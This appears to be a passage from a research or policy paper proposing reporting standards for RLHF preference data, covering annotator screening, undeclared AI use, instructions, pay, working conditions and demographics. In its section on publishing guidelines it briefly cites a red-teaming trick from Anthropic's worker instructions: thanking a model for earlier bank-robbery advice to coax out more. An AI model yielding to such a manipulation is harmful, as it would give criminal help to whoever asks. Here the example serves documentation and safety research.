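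If chatbots made 1% of the comparisons in a dataset, they could change the overall share preferring answer A by at most one percentage point, which would rarely matter for the dataset as a whole. But in the pool with an effective number of 7.7 annotators, one of the five busiest could be a heavy chatbot user, and that person alone would account for 16% of all comparisons.

### The limits of detection

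Preference judgments are particularly hard to check for AI use because each may consist of a single click. Xu and Malkin relied mainly on signs of copying and pasting, which a click doesn't leave. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions clearly prohibiting AI. Asking annotators to write a short justification, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, at least gives the developer some text to examine.

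Attention checks can help detect software that completes a whole task by itself. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but 17% of AI agents passed a check based on a video. A person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot which answer is better would still pass.

High agreement doesn't show that a human did the work either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, crowdworkers and the original human coders on tasks from 14 published papers. Agreement between the models and the original coders closely followed agreement among humans, on both easy and difficult tasks, while crowdworkers agreed with the original coders less. A developer who removed annotators with low agreement could therefore keep those who used chatbots and remove some who did the work themselves.

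Even a fairly good detector can be misleading when AI use is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-assisted judgments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 1% of all judgments are AI-assisted, only about 15% of the flagged judgments are AI-assisted, so excluding everything flagged would mostly remove human work. If 80% are AI-assisted, almost 99% of the judgments the same rule removes would be AI-assisted.

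Researchers also differ in what they do with suspected cases. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers they believed a chatbot had written. Of those 44 researchers, 57% excluded such answers, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept them without special treatment (respondents could choose more than one option). Two teams that both report checking for AI use may therefore have done opposite things with the answers they suspected.

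### AI-suggested and fully AI-made labels

Developers can also use AI openly, for example by showing annotators a model's suggested label. This can save time, but it can also make annotators seem to agree more than they would on their own. Suppose each annotator would independently choose answer A 70% of the time, so that two of them agree on 58% of pairs. If the model always suggests A, and each annotator accepts the suggestion half the time without further thought, they choose A 85% of the time and agree on 74.5% of pairs. Screening produced the same increase in the earlier example. To measure the influence of the suggestion, developers can record each annotator's answer before and after showing the suggestion.

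A standard shouldn't assume that annotators' use of AI is always bad. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, about half of those who answered the question accepted some AI use, for instance in factual tasks. An annotator who asks a model to find errors in a program may judge the program more accurately. But the same help can defeat the purpose of collecting the data if the aim is to learn what people prefer.

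Some preference labels come entirely from a language model, and training on them is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This is a legitimate method if the developer describes it correctly. If a vendor or a paper calls the result human feedback, readers will mistake a model's tendencies for people's opinions. The studies of crowdworkers can't show how often vendors present model labels as human feedback, and the practice may not be detectable from agreement rates.

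Datasets that mix human and machine-made labels need a record of whether a person or a model made each label. Suppose people made 70% of the comparisons and chose A 55% of the time, while a model made the other 30% and chose A 90% of the time. The pooled share for A is 65.5%. A reader who knows only that share and that the dataset is "partly synthetic" can't work out how often people chose A.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for reports on machine annotation to include the exact model and version, the prompts, the sampling settings and how the researchers validated the output. Sehgal and colleagues, for example, named the model that identified assisted submissions, GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared its decisions with human annotations of 100 submissions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

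Saying only that a model's labels were "checked by humans" is too vague to serve as validation. If reviewers changed 2% of the labels, the model may have been very accurate, or the reviewers may have approved whatever they saw. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many labels the reviewers checked and whether they judged the answers before seeing the model's choice.

### Proposed wording

Most of this information already exists in a developer's records, so reporting it takes little work. Developers can describe how they chose their test questions and include one or two retired examples, because publishing the questions still in use would help future candidates cheat. Contracts may also forbid a developer to name its vendor, in which case the type of vendor and the countries where it recruits will often be enough.

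The items could read as follows:

1. Name each source of annotators, or describe it if you cannot name it. Give the number of people and the share of judgments from each.
2. State who was eligible and describe any screening test, including its length, its passing score and how you chose the questions. Say whether the test measured agreement with your own judgments.
3. Give every rule for removing people or judgments, and say whether you set it before seeing the labels. Report your main result with and without the removals, or release the removed judgments with a mark.
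4. Report how many people and judgments remained at each stage, from the first invitation you can count to the final dataset. Count removals for disagreement separately.
5. Give the number of annotators in the final pool and the effective number, both overall and for each main language and type of task.
6. State which AI tools annotators could use and what suggestions you showed them. Explain how you looked for undeclared AI use and what you did with suspected cases.
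7. If a model made or suggested any labels, give their share of the total and mark them in the data. Name the model and version, and provide the prompt and sampling settings. State how many of these labels people checked, whether they saw the model's choice first, and how many they changed. Do not describe a label as human feedback unless a person made the judgment.

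## Instructions, training and the rating interface

The same people can give different labels if a developer asks them a different question. What their choice means depends not only on the displayed wording, such as "Which answer is better?", but also on the written guidelines and their versions, the examples, the training and later feedback, the answer scale, whether annotators could declare a tie, any time limits, and the order in which the answers appeared.

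Some of these details take one sentence to report. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in chatbots, reproduces the page its annotators saw, which let them move on only after 20 seconds. Readers therefore know that annotators spent at least 20 seconds on each pair, though some may have waited without reading. Answer order can be reported just as briefly. Suppose a new model and an old one are equally good, but in 10% of judgments the annotator picks the left-hand answer without looking. The new model wins 55% of the time if its answers always appear on the left, and 50% if the software randomizes the sides.

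### A rubric, an opinion or someone else's opinion

Some projects give annotators a rubric (a set of rules to apply), and others ask for the annotator's own opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* sought opinions, so it asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive and avoided suggesting that a more personalized answer was better.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer against fixed requirements for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the answers as a whole. They also see a language model's analysis of what the user wanted, which can raise agreement, as a suggested label can.

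In a third arrangement, annotators judge on behalf of somebody else. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used six annotators, who compared answers to coding prompts from the point of view of a described user. They were explicitly instructed that correctness was not the criterion, so the preferred program might not run. Asking people what they think the public would prefer is yet another question. All these projects could store their results as "chosen" and "rejected" answers, and a developer who merged the files would be training on judgments about several different questions.

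### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the early public preference datasets. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke bad behavior, they picked the more harmful answer, so anyone training a harmless model has to reverse those choices.

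Workers were mostly free to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, but the paper's appendix reproduces excerpts from detailed instructions with worked examples. One example calls an invented flight price a terrible response that workers should never reward. The instructions also ask workers to check facts and to distrust every web link. Yet the main text says the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and that workers often preferred answers containing dead links. Readers need both the instructions and the main text to learn that there was a rule against invented facts and that workers didn't always follow it. The detailed instructions were on a separate page that workers reached through a link, so some may never have opened them.

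The meaning of "harmful" also changed during the project. At what the paper calls an intermediate stage, the researchers sent about 30 regular workers a Slack message with advanced suggestions. One suggestion was to ask for important information and treat factual errors in the answer as harmful. The message did not go to a larger group of occasional workers, who mostly did red-teaming. After that, the two groups could differ on whether a confident mistake about a medicine counted as harmful.

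The interface let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong. This can make people seem more decided than they were. Suppose 36 of 100 judgments clearly favor answer A, 24 clearly favor B, and 40 are near-ties that split evenly. A wins 56% of all judgments, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Without the near-ties, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41. During the last phase of collection, some workers could also rewrite an answer, and the dataset recorded their version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of that phase's data, but in those cases a human partly wrote the winning answer.

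### Community Alignment

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how preferences differ between people. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose their preferred answer from four, in conversations of two to four turns. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and annotators wrote the others. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons.

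The annotators' choices are meant as opinions, but the annotators still went through training, and the researchers audited their written explanations. Anyone using the labels as opinions should check whether the training taught annotators how to use the interface or which reasons count as good ones.

Raters can only express preferences among the answers they are shown, so the way those answers were produced matters too. For the opening turn, three of the four answers came from a model instructed to represent diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Zhang and colleagues did this because four answers sampled in the ordinary way tend to be similar. On average, only 15% of such sets included an answer expressing traditional values, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for diversity. However, chatbot users rarely choose among answers written to differ,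 so an answer's popularity in this dataset may not predict how well it would do in ordinary use.

| | Helpful and harmless data | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators chose | The more helpful and honest of two answers or, in red-teaming, the more harmful | The preferred answer out of four |
| Whose standard | Mostly the worker's own, with guidance that changed during the project | The annotator's own |
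| Can a user follow one person across prompts? | No | Yes |
| Can a user see how people split on one prompt? | No, each prompt has one annotator | Yes, 2,582 prompts have at least ten |
| Written reasons | None | For 44% of comparisons |

The sizes of the two datasets are hard to compare because a comparison means something different in each. In Community Alignment, 67 comparisons over 26 conversations is about 2.6 per conversation, which fits one choice per turn. Each choice implies that one answer beat three others, so the dataset yields roughly 700,000 pairs, though it doesn't rank the three rejected answers. In Anthropic's data, one comparison is one pair. Zhang and colleagues also credit Anthropic's data to 115 annotators, but that is the number of occasional workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Another 28 regular workers answered it separately, so the count seems to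 leave out the people with the most practice.

### Experiments on wording, scale and layout

People change their minds even when the question stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. So if a third of the answers differ after an experiment changes the format, that alone does not show that the format had an effect.

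Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) had 13 crowdworkers rate single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most of the mismatches were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of pairs). The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

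Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked one worker's paired comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, is 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0). If format made no difference, the second figure should be clearly higher, because it compares the pooled judgments of three people on each side, which are steadier than one person's. So the format probably had some effect, but measuring how much would have required a second group of three workers repeating the same format.

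The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers in pairs, those picked by the rankings model beat a reference model's answers 45.1% of the time, and those picked by the ratings model did so 39.2% of the time. When people rated answers singly, the ratings model came out slightly ahead. A paper that reported only one of these evaluations would give readers a reason to choose a training method that the other evaluation doesn't support.

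Layout alone can also change labels. In the hate-speech experiment mentioned earlier, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023, *Annotation Sensitivity*) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets, with the same definitions and tutorial.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
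| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators used each of the two labels least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they used whichever label came second less often, perhaps because they were tired.

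Preference projects also ask annotators several things in a row. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 annotators say which of two answers seemed more human and which they preferred, with both questions on the same screen. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) had annotators highlight passages in both answers before choosing one. Judging which answer seems more human, or highlighting passages, could draw annotators' attention to something they would otherwise have ignored. Neither design tests this, but both papers show the interface, so readers can consider the possibility.

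Examples in the instructions can steer annotators too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language datasets, mostly collections of questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one obvious pattern, such as opening with "How long", and so did about 61% of the collected items. In a small test with ten participants, 68% of questions about the duration of events followed the pattern when the instructions had examples, compared with 38% when they had none. For a second task, the shares were 32% and 8%. These people were writing questions, so the results don't show that examples change preferences between answers, but they do matter for datasets whose annotators write their own prompts. In its Slack message, Anthropic suggested asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, so such requests may be more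 common in its data than in real use.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the only one of these experiments that changed just the wording of a preference question. People compared pairs of routes in a simple driving game, and the standards for comparing them included the points collected and how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Training people in a standard made their choices follow it closely, but when they moved on to a new game, this effect disappeared for one standard, possibly because the training had tired them. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some standards in some settings. It is uncertain whether these results apply to chatbot answers, since choosing between two texts is a different task from judging a sequence of moves. If they do, a dataset that prints its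 question but not how its raters were trained omits the more influential part.

Evidence on the number of points in a scale is less direct. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected five-point ratings from 1,095 people and used the ratings to train models to produce less toxic answers. Training on the original ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on a two-point version. But the researchers made the two-point version by recoding the same ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the experiment measures what a developer loses by simplifying ratings after collection, and people shown only two options might answer differently.

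Kern and colleagues left open whether language models are sensitive to layout when they do the labeling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that they are. Changing the order of eight criteria for judging business ventures significantly changed GPT-5's scores on five of them. A developer who uses machine-made labels should therefore also report the order of questions.

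The exact order in which people saw the items seems to matter less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the first three suggestions made no difference to how they handled the next seven. The evidence that one item affects the next is partly anecdotal. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) said that texts seemed less subjective when they came after a run of highly subjective ones. Showing items to each person in a random order prevents such effects from all shifting the ratings in the same direction, so a standard can ask whether the order was random without requiring the full sequence.

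### Can developers publish the guidelines in full?

Publishing the complete guidelines isn't always enough. NVIDIA published its guidelines for HelpSteer3, but readers still don't know whether one vendor trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts. Publishing them in full also isn't always possible, and four cases are especially awkward.

Guidelines may change every week, so a developer should publish every version with its date and store a version number with each judgment. Suppose a project has six equal weekly batches. For the first three weeks, the guidelines ask for thorough answers, and annotators prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. Then a revision asks for brevity, and the share falls to 60%. The share across the whole dataset is 70%, which doesn't match the rate in any week. With version numbers, a user who wants brief answers can keep only the second half. The developer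 needs to explain only revisions that could change a label, not corrected typos.

Coaching in chat channels, such as Anthropic's discussions of hard cases on Slack, is harder to document. Publishing the logs would expose the workers, who might then stop asking questions. A developer can avoid this by instead listing each ruling with its date, the type of case, the decision and which annotators received it. Anthropic included its Slack message in the paper, which shows that group announcements, at least, are easy to publish. The list won't cover phone calls and private messages, but the developer can report that they took place and roughly how many annotators were involved.

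Safety guidelines can often be published even when they describe harmful content. Anthropic published the instruction sheet for its red-teaming workers, which told them the project was confidential and suggested tricks such as thanking the model for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and asking for more. If a passage contains working instructions for making a poison, or would tell attackers what a current filter lets through, the developer can remove it, mark the gap, give the reason and keep the rule. A note such as "Example removed because it contains a recipe; annotators had to reject any answer that named quantities" still gives readers the rule. If the note were only "Withheld for safety", readers couldn't tell whether annotators had to reject every answer on the subject, in which case a harmless overview would lose to a refusal. Rules about a filter can be published once the filter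 has been replaced.

A vendor may own its training slides. The developer can still publish whatever it wrote itself and describe how long the training lasted, what it covered, whether trainees received corrections, and what they had to do to pass. If the vendor won't allow even that, the developer should say so, so that readers know to be careful when comparing the strength of preferences across vendors. Developers can include a right to publish in new contracts.

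A company may also regard its guidelines as a trade secret because they define its product's personality. That is a fair reason to keep unreleased data private, but a much weaker one once the company publishes a claim that annotators preferred its model, because the claim is unclear without the criterion the annotators applied.

Screenshots help in all these cases because they record what annotators saw and take almost no effort to include. They need a few lines of text to explain what the software did that they don't show, such as swapping the answers at random or blocking the next button for 20 seconds.

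### Proposed wording

1. Give the exact question and the instructions annotators saw, including all examples. State whether you asked them to apply your rules, give their own opinion or judge on behalf of someone else.
2. Date each version of the instructions and record which version applied to each judgment. List the changes that could have altered a label.
3. Describe the training and any later feedback, including how long it lasted, who gave it and whether you corrected people who disagreed with you. List your rulings on hard cases, with dates and recipients.
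4. Give every option on the answer scale and say whether annotators could choose a tie. Explain how you converted, merged or dropped ties and weak preferences.
5. Provide a screenshot of each type of screen. State the order of the questions, whether you randomized the order of answers and items, and any time limits.
6. State how many answers annotators saw together, which models wrote them and whether you prompted those models to make the answers differ.
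7. If you withhold any of this, mark the gap and give the reason. Describe the missing rule closely enough for a reader to tell which answer it favored.

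## Pay and working conditions

Pay should be reported because it can affect how annotators work and because readers may want to know whether the developer treated them fairly. Two annotators with the same instructions can work differently if one is paid by the hour and the other by the comparison. To interpret the data, a reader therefore mainly needs to know what raised or lowered an annotator's pay. Judging fairness requires knowing how much annotators took home per hour, counting unpaid hours, and what that money buys where they live.

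### What each pay scheme rewards

If a developer pays $1 per comparison, someone who takes three minutes to read both answers closely earns $20 an hour, while someone who skims them in one minute earns $60. Skimming may favor answers that look good at a glance, so paying per comparison could bias the labels toward those answers. An hourly wage removes the reward for speed, but people who aren't concentrating still get paid.

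The pay scheme also influences who takes the job. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) let data-entry workers choose between a fixed wage and a piece rate, which pays for each unit of work. One group in the 2026 version of the paper chose between $0.15 for five minutes of typing and $0.03 per unit, so anyone who expected to finish more than five units would earn more from the piece rate. Herbst found that fixed pay weakened effort and attracted less productive workers. However, the fastest workers aren't necessarily the ones a developer wants for preference annotation.

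Bonuses are harder to design for opinions than for typing. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, and the developer pays a bonus for agreeing with another annotator chosen at random. Someone who prefers B has a 30% chance of the bonus if they answer honestly and a 70% chance if they choose A. If everyone who prefers B chooses A for this reason, the recorded share for A rises to 100%, and the perfect agreement looks like a sign of quality.

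Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose basing the bonus on answers to hidden test questions whose correct answers are nearly certain. They choose the response pairs for which a reward model's predictions have the highest confidence. People rarely disagree about such pairs, so annotators are under less pressure to hide honest disagreement. In an experiment with 90 annotators, which did not vary pay, the hidden questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

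A bonus can also reward consistency. *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of geological faults, paid an extra $1 for each batch in which an annotator's consistency score passed a threshold. Annotators with minority opinions can earn such a bonus, but so can those who always pick the longer answer.

Penalties can distort ratings as well. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) allowed lower pay when a participant's subjective ratings showed little or no variation. Anyone who knew this had a reason to vary their ratings, even if they found every answer equally good. People's beliefs about their pay therefore matter as much as the pay itself. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) promised writers bonuses based on quality but later paid everyone the same $1, so only the promise could affect their writing.

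On crowd platforms, whoever posts a task can reject finished work and pay nothing, as Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) explains. An annotator who fears rejection may choose the answer they think the developer wants. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) lets readers judge this risk by stating when it withheld payment: after two failed attention checks in one survey, or a failed comprehension check at the start.

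The effort an answer takes also affects what annotators report. Beck, in a dissertation on annotation methods, found that people corrected fewer AI-suggested labels when reporting an error meant entering the right value themselves. If an interface requires a written reason only for strong preferences, annotators paid a fixed amount per comparison have an incentive to report weak ones.

### An experiment on rules and bonuses

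Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested instructions and pay together in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to judge whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. They randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of instructions. About half could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

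| Instructions | Content | Accuracy | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | No steps, but a doorstep of up to 2 cm is allowed; ramps must be safe and have a handrail | 85.6% | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, but a small doorstep is allowed if technically necessary; ramps must be safe | 76.8% | 40% |
| Standard | Wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help | 74.9% | 43% |

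The bonus had a much smaller effect than the rules. Average accuracy was 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it, although people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds compared with 2.47). People with the full rules reached 86.7% with the bonus. They were the only group in which the bonus made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, perhaps because extra care helps little when people don't know what to look for.

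The group that was given the rules did better partly because the researchers had used the same rules to label the correct answers. Only that group knew that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier, so people in the other groups could lose points for a reasonable interpretation of "accessible".

The experiment is most informative about preference data when annotators apply a rubric, such as a company's house style. Clear rules should help them do so, and a bonus for following the rules makes sense. When a developer wants annotators' opinions, there is no correct answer to reward, and a detailed rule would replace those opinions with the developer's own. A bonus may still make people slow down, as it did in the experiment, but that wouldn't necessarily make their choices more honest.

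The paper also shows how a reported amount can be ambiguous. It gives the basic pay as £4.50 for a task that took 4.68 minutes on average, or about £58 an hour. But the instructions for the bonus groups gave the rate as £4.50 per hour, which would be about 35p for the task. Depending on which is correct, the bonus was worth either two-thirds of the basic pay or more than eight times the basic pay, so the strength of the incentive is unclear.

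In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, people on Prolific were paid between $7.25 and $14.50 per hour for a task of about 30 minutes. Higher pay went with fewer dropouts and greater accuracy. But pay can also be too high. One Amazon Mechanical Turk worker surveyed in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) explained that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* found that accuracy in labeling images fell only slightly as viewing time decreased, and recommends time limits to make hourly earnings more equal. However, a time limit that works for labeling images could be far too short for comparing two long answers.

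None of these experiments varied pay for people comparing chatbot answers. Still, the evidence that a pay scheme changes behavior is good enough that researchers should describe the scheme they used. There is much less reason to think that a raise from $15 to $20 an hour would change which answer people prefer, so the main reason to report the amount is fairness.

### Why "above minimum wage" says little

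Hourly pay for work paid by the task is the payment divided by the hours worked. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) reports paying annotators $5 for 40 samples, which it estimates would take at most 30 minutes, or 45 seconds per sample. It therefore gives the rate as $10 an hour, above the minimum wage. If each sample took 75 seconds, the batch would take 50 minutes and the rate would be $6 an hour, below the US federal minimum of $7.25.

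Candidates for this job also had a ten-minute interview and a ten-item test. The table shows what hourly pay would be if the interview and test together took 20 unpaid minutes, and if the developer then rejected some of the work.

| Time counted and work paid for | 30 minutes per batch | 50 minutes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation time only | $10.00 | $6.00 |
| With 20 unpaid minutes, one batch | $6.00 | $4.29 |
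| With 20 unpaid minutes, ten batches | $9.38 | $5.77 |
| The same, with one of the ten batches rejected | $8.44 | $5.19 |

The unpaid test lowers effective hourly pay much more for someone who gets only one batch than for someone who gets ten. People who fail the test earn nothing, and a wage calculated from the final annotator pool excludes them.

Hourly pay is better calculated from observed task times than from estimates. The worked example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting crowdsourced datasets, describes a project that paid $6.25 for 40 tweets, aimed for $25 an hour, and checked its 15-minute estimate during the work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* raised payments whenever tasks took too long for workers to earn $12 an hour at the original rate. Some workers can still earn too little even when the average is on target. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022)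 examined three surveys that paid everyone a flat rate and found that 76.5% of workers earned more than the intended hourly wage and 23.5% earned less. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that flat rates penalize slow or careful annotators, who may be the ones a developer most wants to keep.

Workers can spend longer waiting for tasks than taking tests. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce hourly pay to $11.76. More than half took qualification tests without pay. The survey circulated through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent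 dissatisfied people, and it also covered content moderators and search raters. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, which found that 34% of their time on the platform was unpaid.

Readers can't judge even an accurate hourly figure without a local comparison. *SafeLawBench* (2025) paid interns with legal expertise about $8.99 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports on advertisements offering attorneys that rate. The minimum wage is a poor benchmark for either group. The better comparison is the usual wage for that profession and place, or the local living wage for unskilled work. A dataset with annotators in several countries, such as Community Alignment by Zhang and colleagues, needs a separate comparison for each country.

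Local prices may also affect the data. *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples* first converted British pay into dollars at the exchange rate. Its second experiment matched purchasing power instead, because a difference in purchasing power could influence who took part and how motivated they were.

### Disturbing content, consent and subcontractors

Some annotators have to view disturbing material. For *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a 2025 report for the news agency AFP, Rojas interviewed a Kenyan worker who had to look at dead bodies and crime scenes without mental health support. In the US survey, 62% of workers had no such support from their employer. These are sufficient ethical reasons to report annotators' exposure to such material, whether or not it affects the labels.

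Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained strain come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of judgments come from people in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, so its overall share rises by three points. If that share was 50% before, the score gap grows from zero to about 0.12. Adding more annotators who work under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

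The numbers are hypothetical. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The validity argument for reporting exposure remains speculative until someone tests it, which would require records that developers rarely release, such as what each person had recently seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks.

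Disturbing tasks can also change who does the annotation, because some people refuse them. If the people who opt out of prompts about suicide tend to have personal experience of it, the labels won't reflect their views on what makes an answer helpful. Developers should report how many people opted out, without asking them why.

Consent is meaningful only if people can refuse. In the US survey, 70% of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Consenting to see such content is also separate from consenting to have one's judgments used. Wang and colleagues report that the vendors for HelpSteer3 completed an ethical review before collection started and obtained consent from all annotators to use their data in training. Such a statement is more informative if it names the reviewing body,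 since a vendor that reviews its own project is less independent than an outside committee.

Subcontracting makes pay and working conditions harder to establish. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the vendor GlobalLogic employs some workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, which often give them no paid leave. People on the same project can therefore have different employers and different reasons to fear losing their jobs.

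### Can developers report what they don't control?

Developers often pay a vendor and may not know how much of the money reaches annotators. Mercor's *Incentive Structures* argues that vendors who charge per task have a motive to hide how they manage people. This motive is plausible, although Mercor promotes hourly pay and so has a commercial interest in the argument. A developer can ask for pay records as a condition of the contract. If the vendor refuses, the developer can report the refusal and the rate the vendor advertised to workers.

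Readers need to know what workers were paid, but not what the developer paid the vendor. Vendors may object that pay is commercial information, which is a reasonable concern about the developer's payment because it would reveal their margin. But they already publish much of the information on worker pay to attract applicants. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. A range is enough where an exact figure would identify one highly paid specialist.

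Vague assurances about pay are a poor substitute for details. Wang and colleagues write that Scale AI aims for "fair and competitive" pay and that active annotators at Translated earn at least their local minimum wage, but they give neither an amount nor a pay scheme. Different incentives could help explain why annotators at the two vendors used the preference scale differently, but readers can't check this.

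A standard should also cover annotators who receive no money. Rapidata, a vendor, says its annotators take part voluntarily and without pay, which it thinks reduces the incentive to cheat. If the standard required only an hourly wage to be reported, readers would not learn what these annotators received instead, if anything.

### Proposed wording

1. State whether annotators earned an hourly wage, a price per task or something other than money. Describe every bonus and penalty, including how you decided who qualified, and say what you told annotators about these rules.
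2. State when you or your vendor could reject work, withhold pay or suspend someone, and how often this happened. Say whether disagreement with you or with other annotators could be a reason.
3. Give the median hourly pay that annotators received and the level below which the lowest-paid quarter fell, for each country and type of work. Use observed times, or mark the figure as an estimate.
4. Say whether annotators received pay for training, tests and waiting, and estimate how long these took. Compare hourly pay with the local living wage or, for specialists, the usual wage in their profession.
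5. Describe any time limits or speed targets and what happened to people who missed them.
6. State what disturbing content annotators saw, what support they had, and whether they could refuse it without losing work or pay. Give the number who opted out.
7. Name the body that reviewed the project's ethics and its decision, or say that there was no review. State what annotators consented to, including any use of their judgments to train models.
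8. Say who employed the annotators, including subcontractors. If a vendor withheld any of this information, say which items are missing and give the advertised pay if you know it.

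## Annotator demographics and privacy

Developers can describe annotators' backgrounds for the pool as a whole or link them to individual judgments. A pool-level description gives summary figures, such as the share of annotators over 50. Linked data connect each judgment to the annotator's characteristics, such as age band, usually through an anonymous identifier, so readers can check whether people over 50 chose different answers. This allows much more analysis, but it also lets anyone who recognizes an annotator look up everything that person chose.

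The usual demographic characteristics are age, gender, ethnicity and country. Attributes more closely related to the task include expertise, fluency in the language of the answers, political views and experience with chatbots.

### Describing a pool and representing a population

A table of annotators' ages and countries describes who took part. The claim that these annotators represent a population is much stronger, because it means the results would be about the same if the whole population had judged the answers.

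For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves in a survey and then talked with several of 21 language models, scoring the answers on a slider. The researchers matched the UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set up 33 national studies, with quotas that kept any one region from dominating. PRISM as a whole therefore doesn't represent any particular population, and even the UK and US samples deviated somewhat from the census.

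A sample matched to the population on three traits can still differ from it on others. Suppose 70% of a matched sample are graduates, compared with 35% of the population. If graduates prefer answer A 70% of the time and everyone else prefers it 50% of the time, the sample will prefer A 64% of the time and the population 57%.

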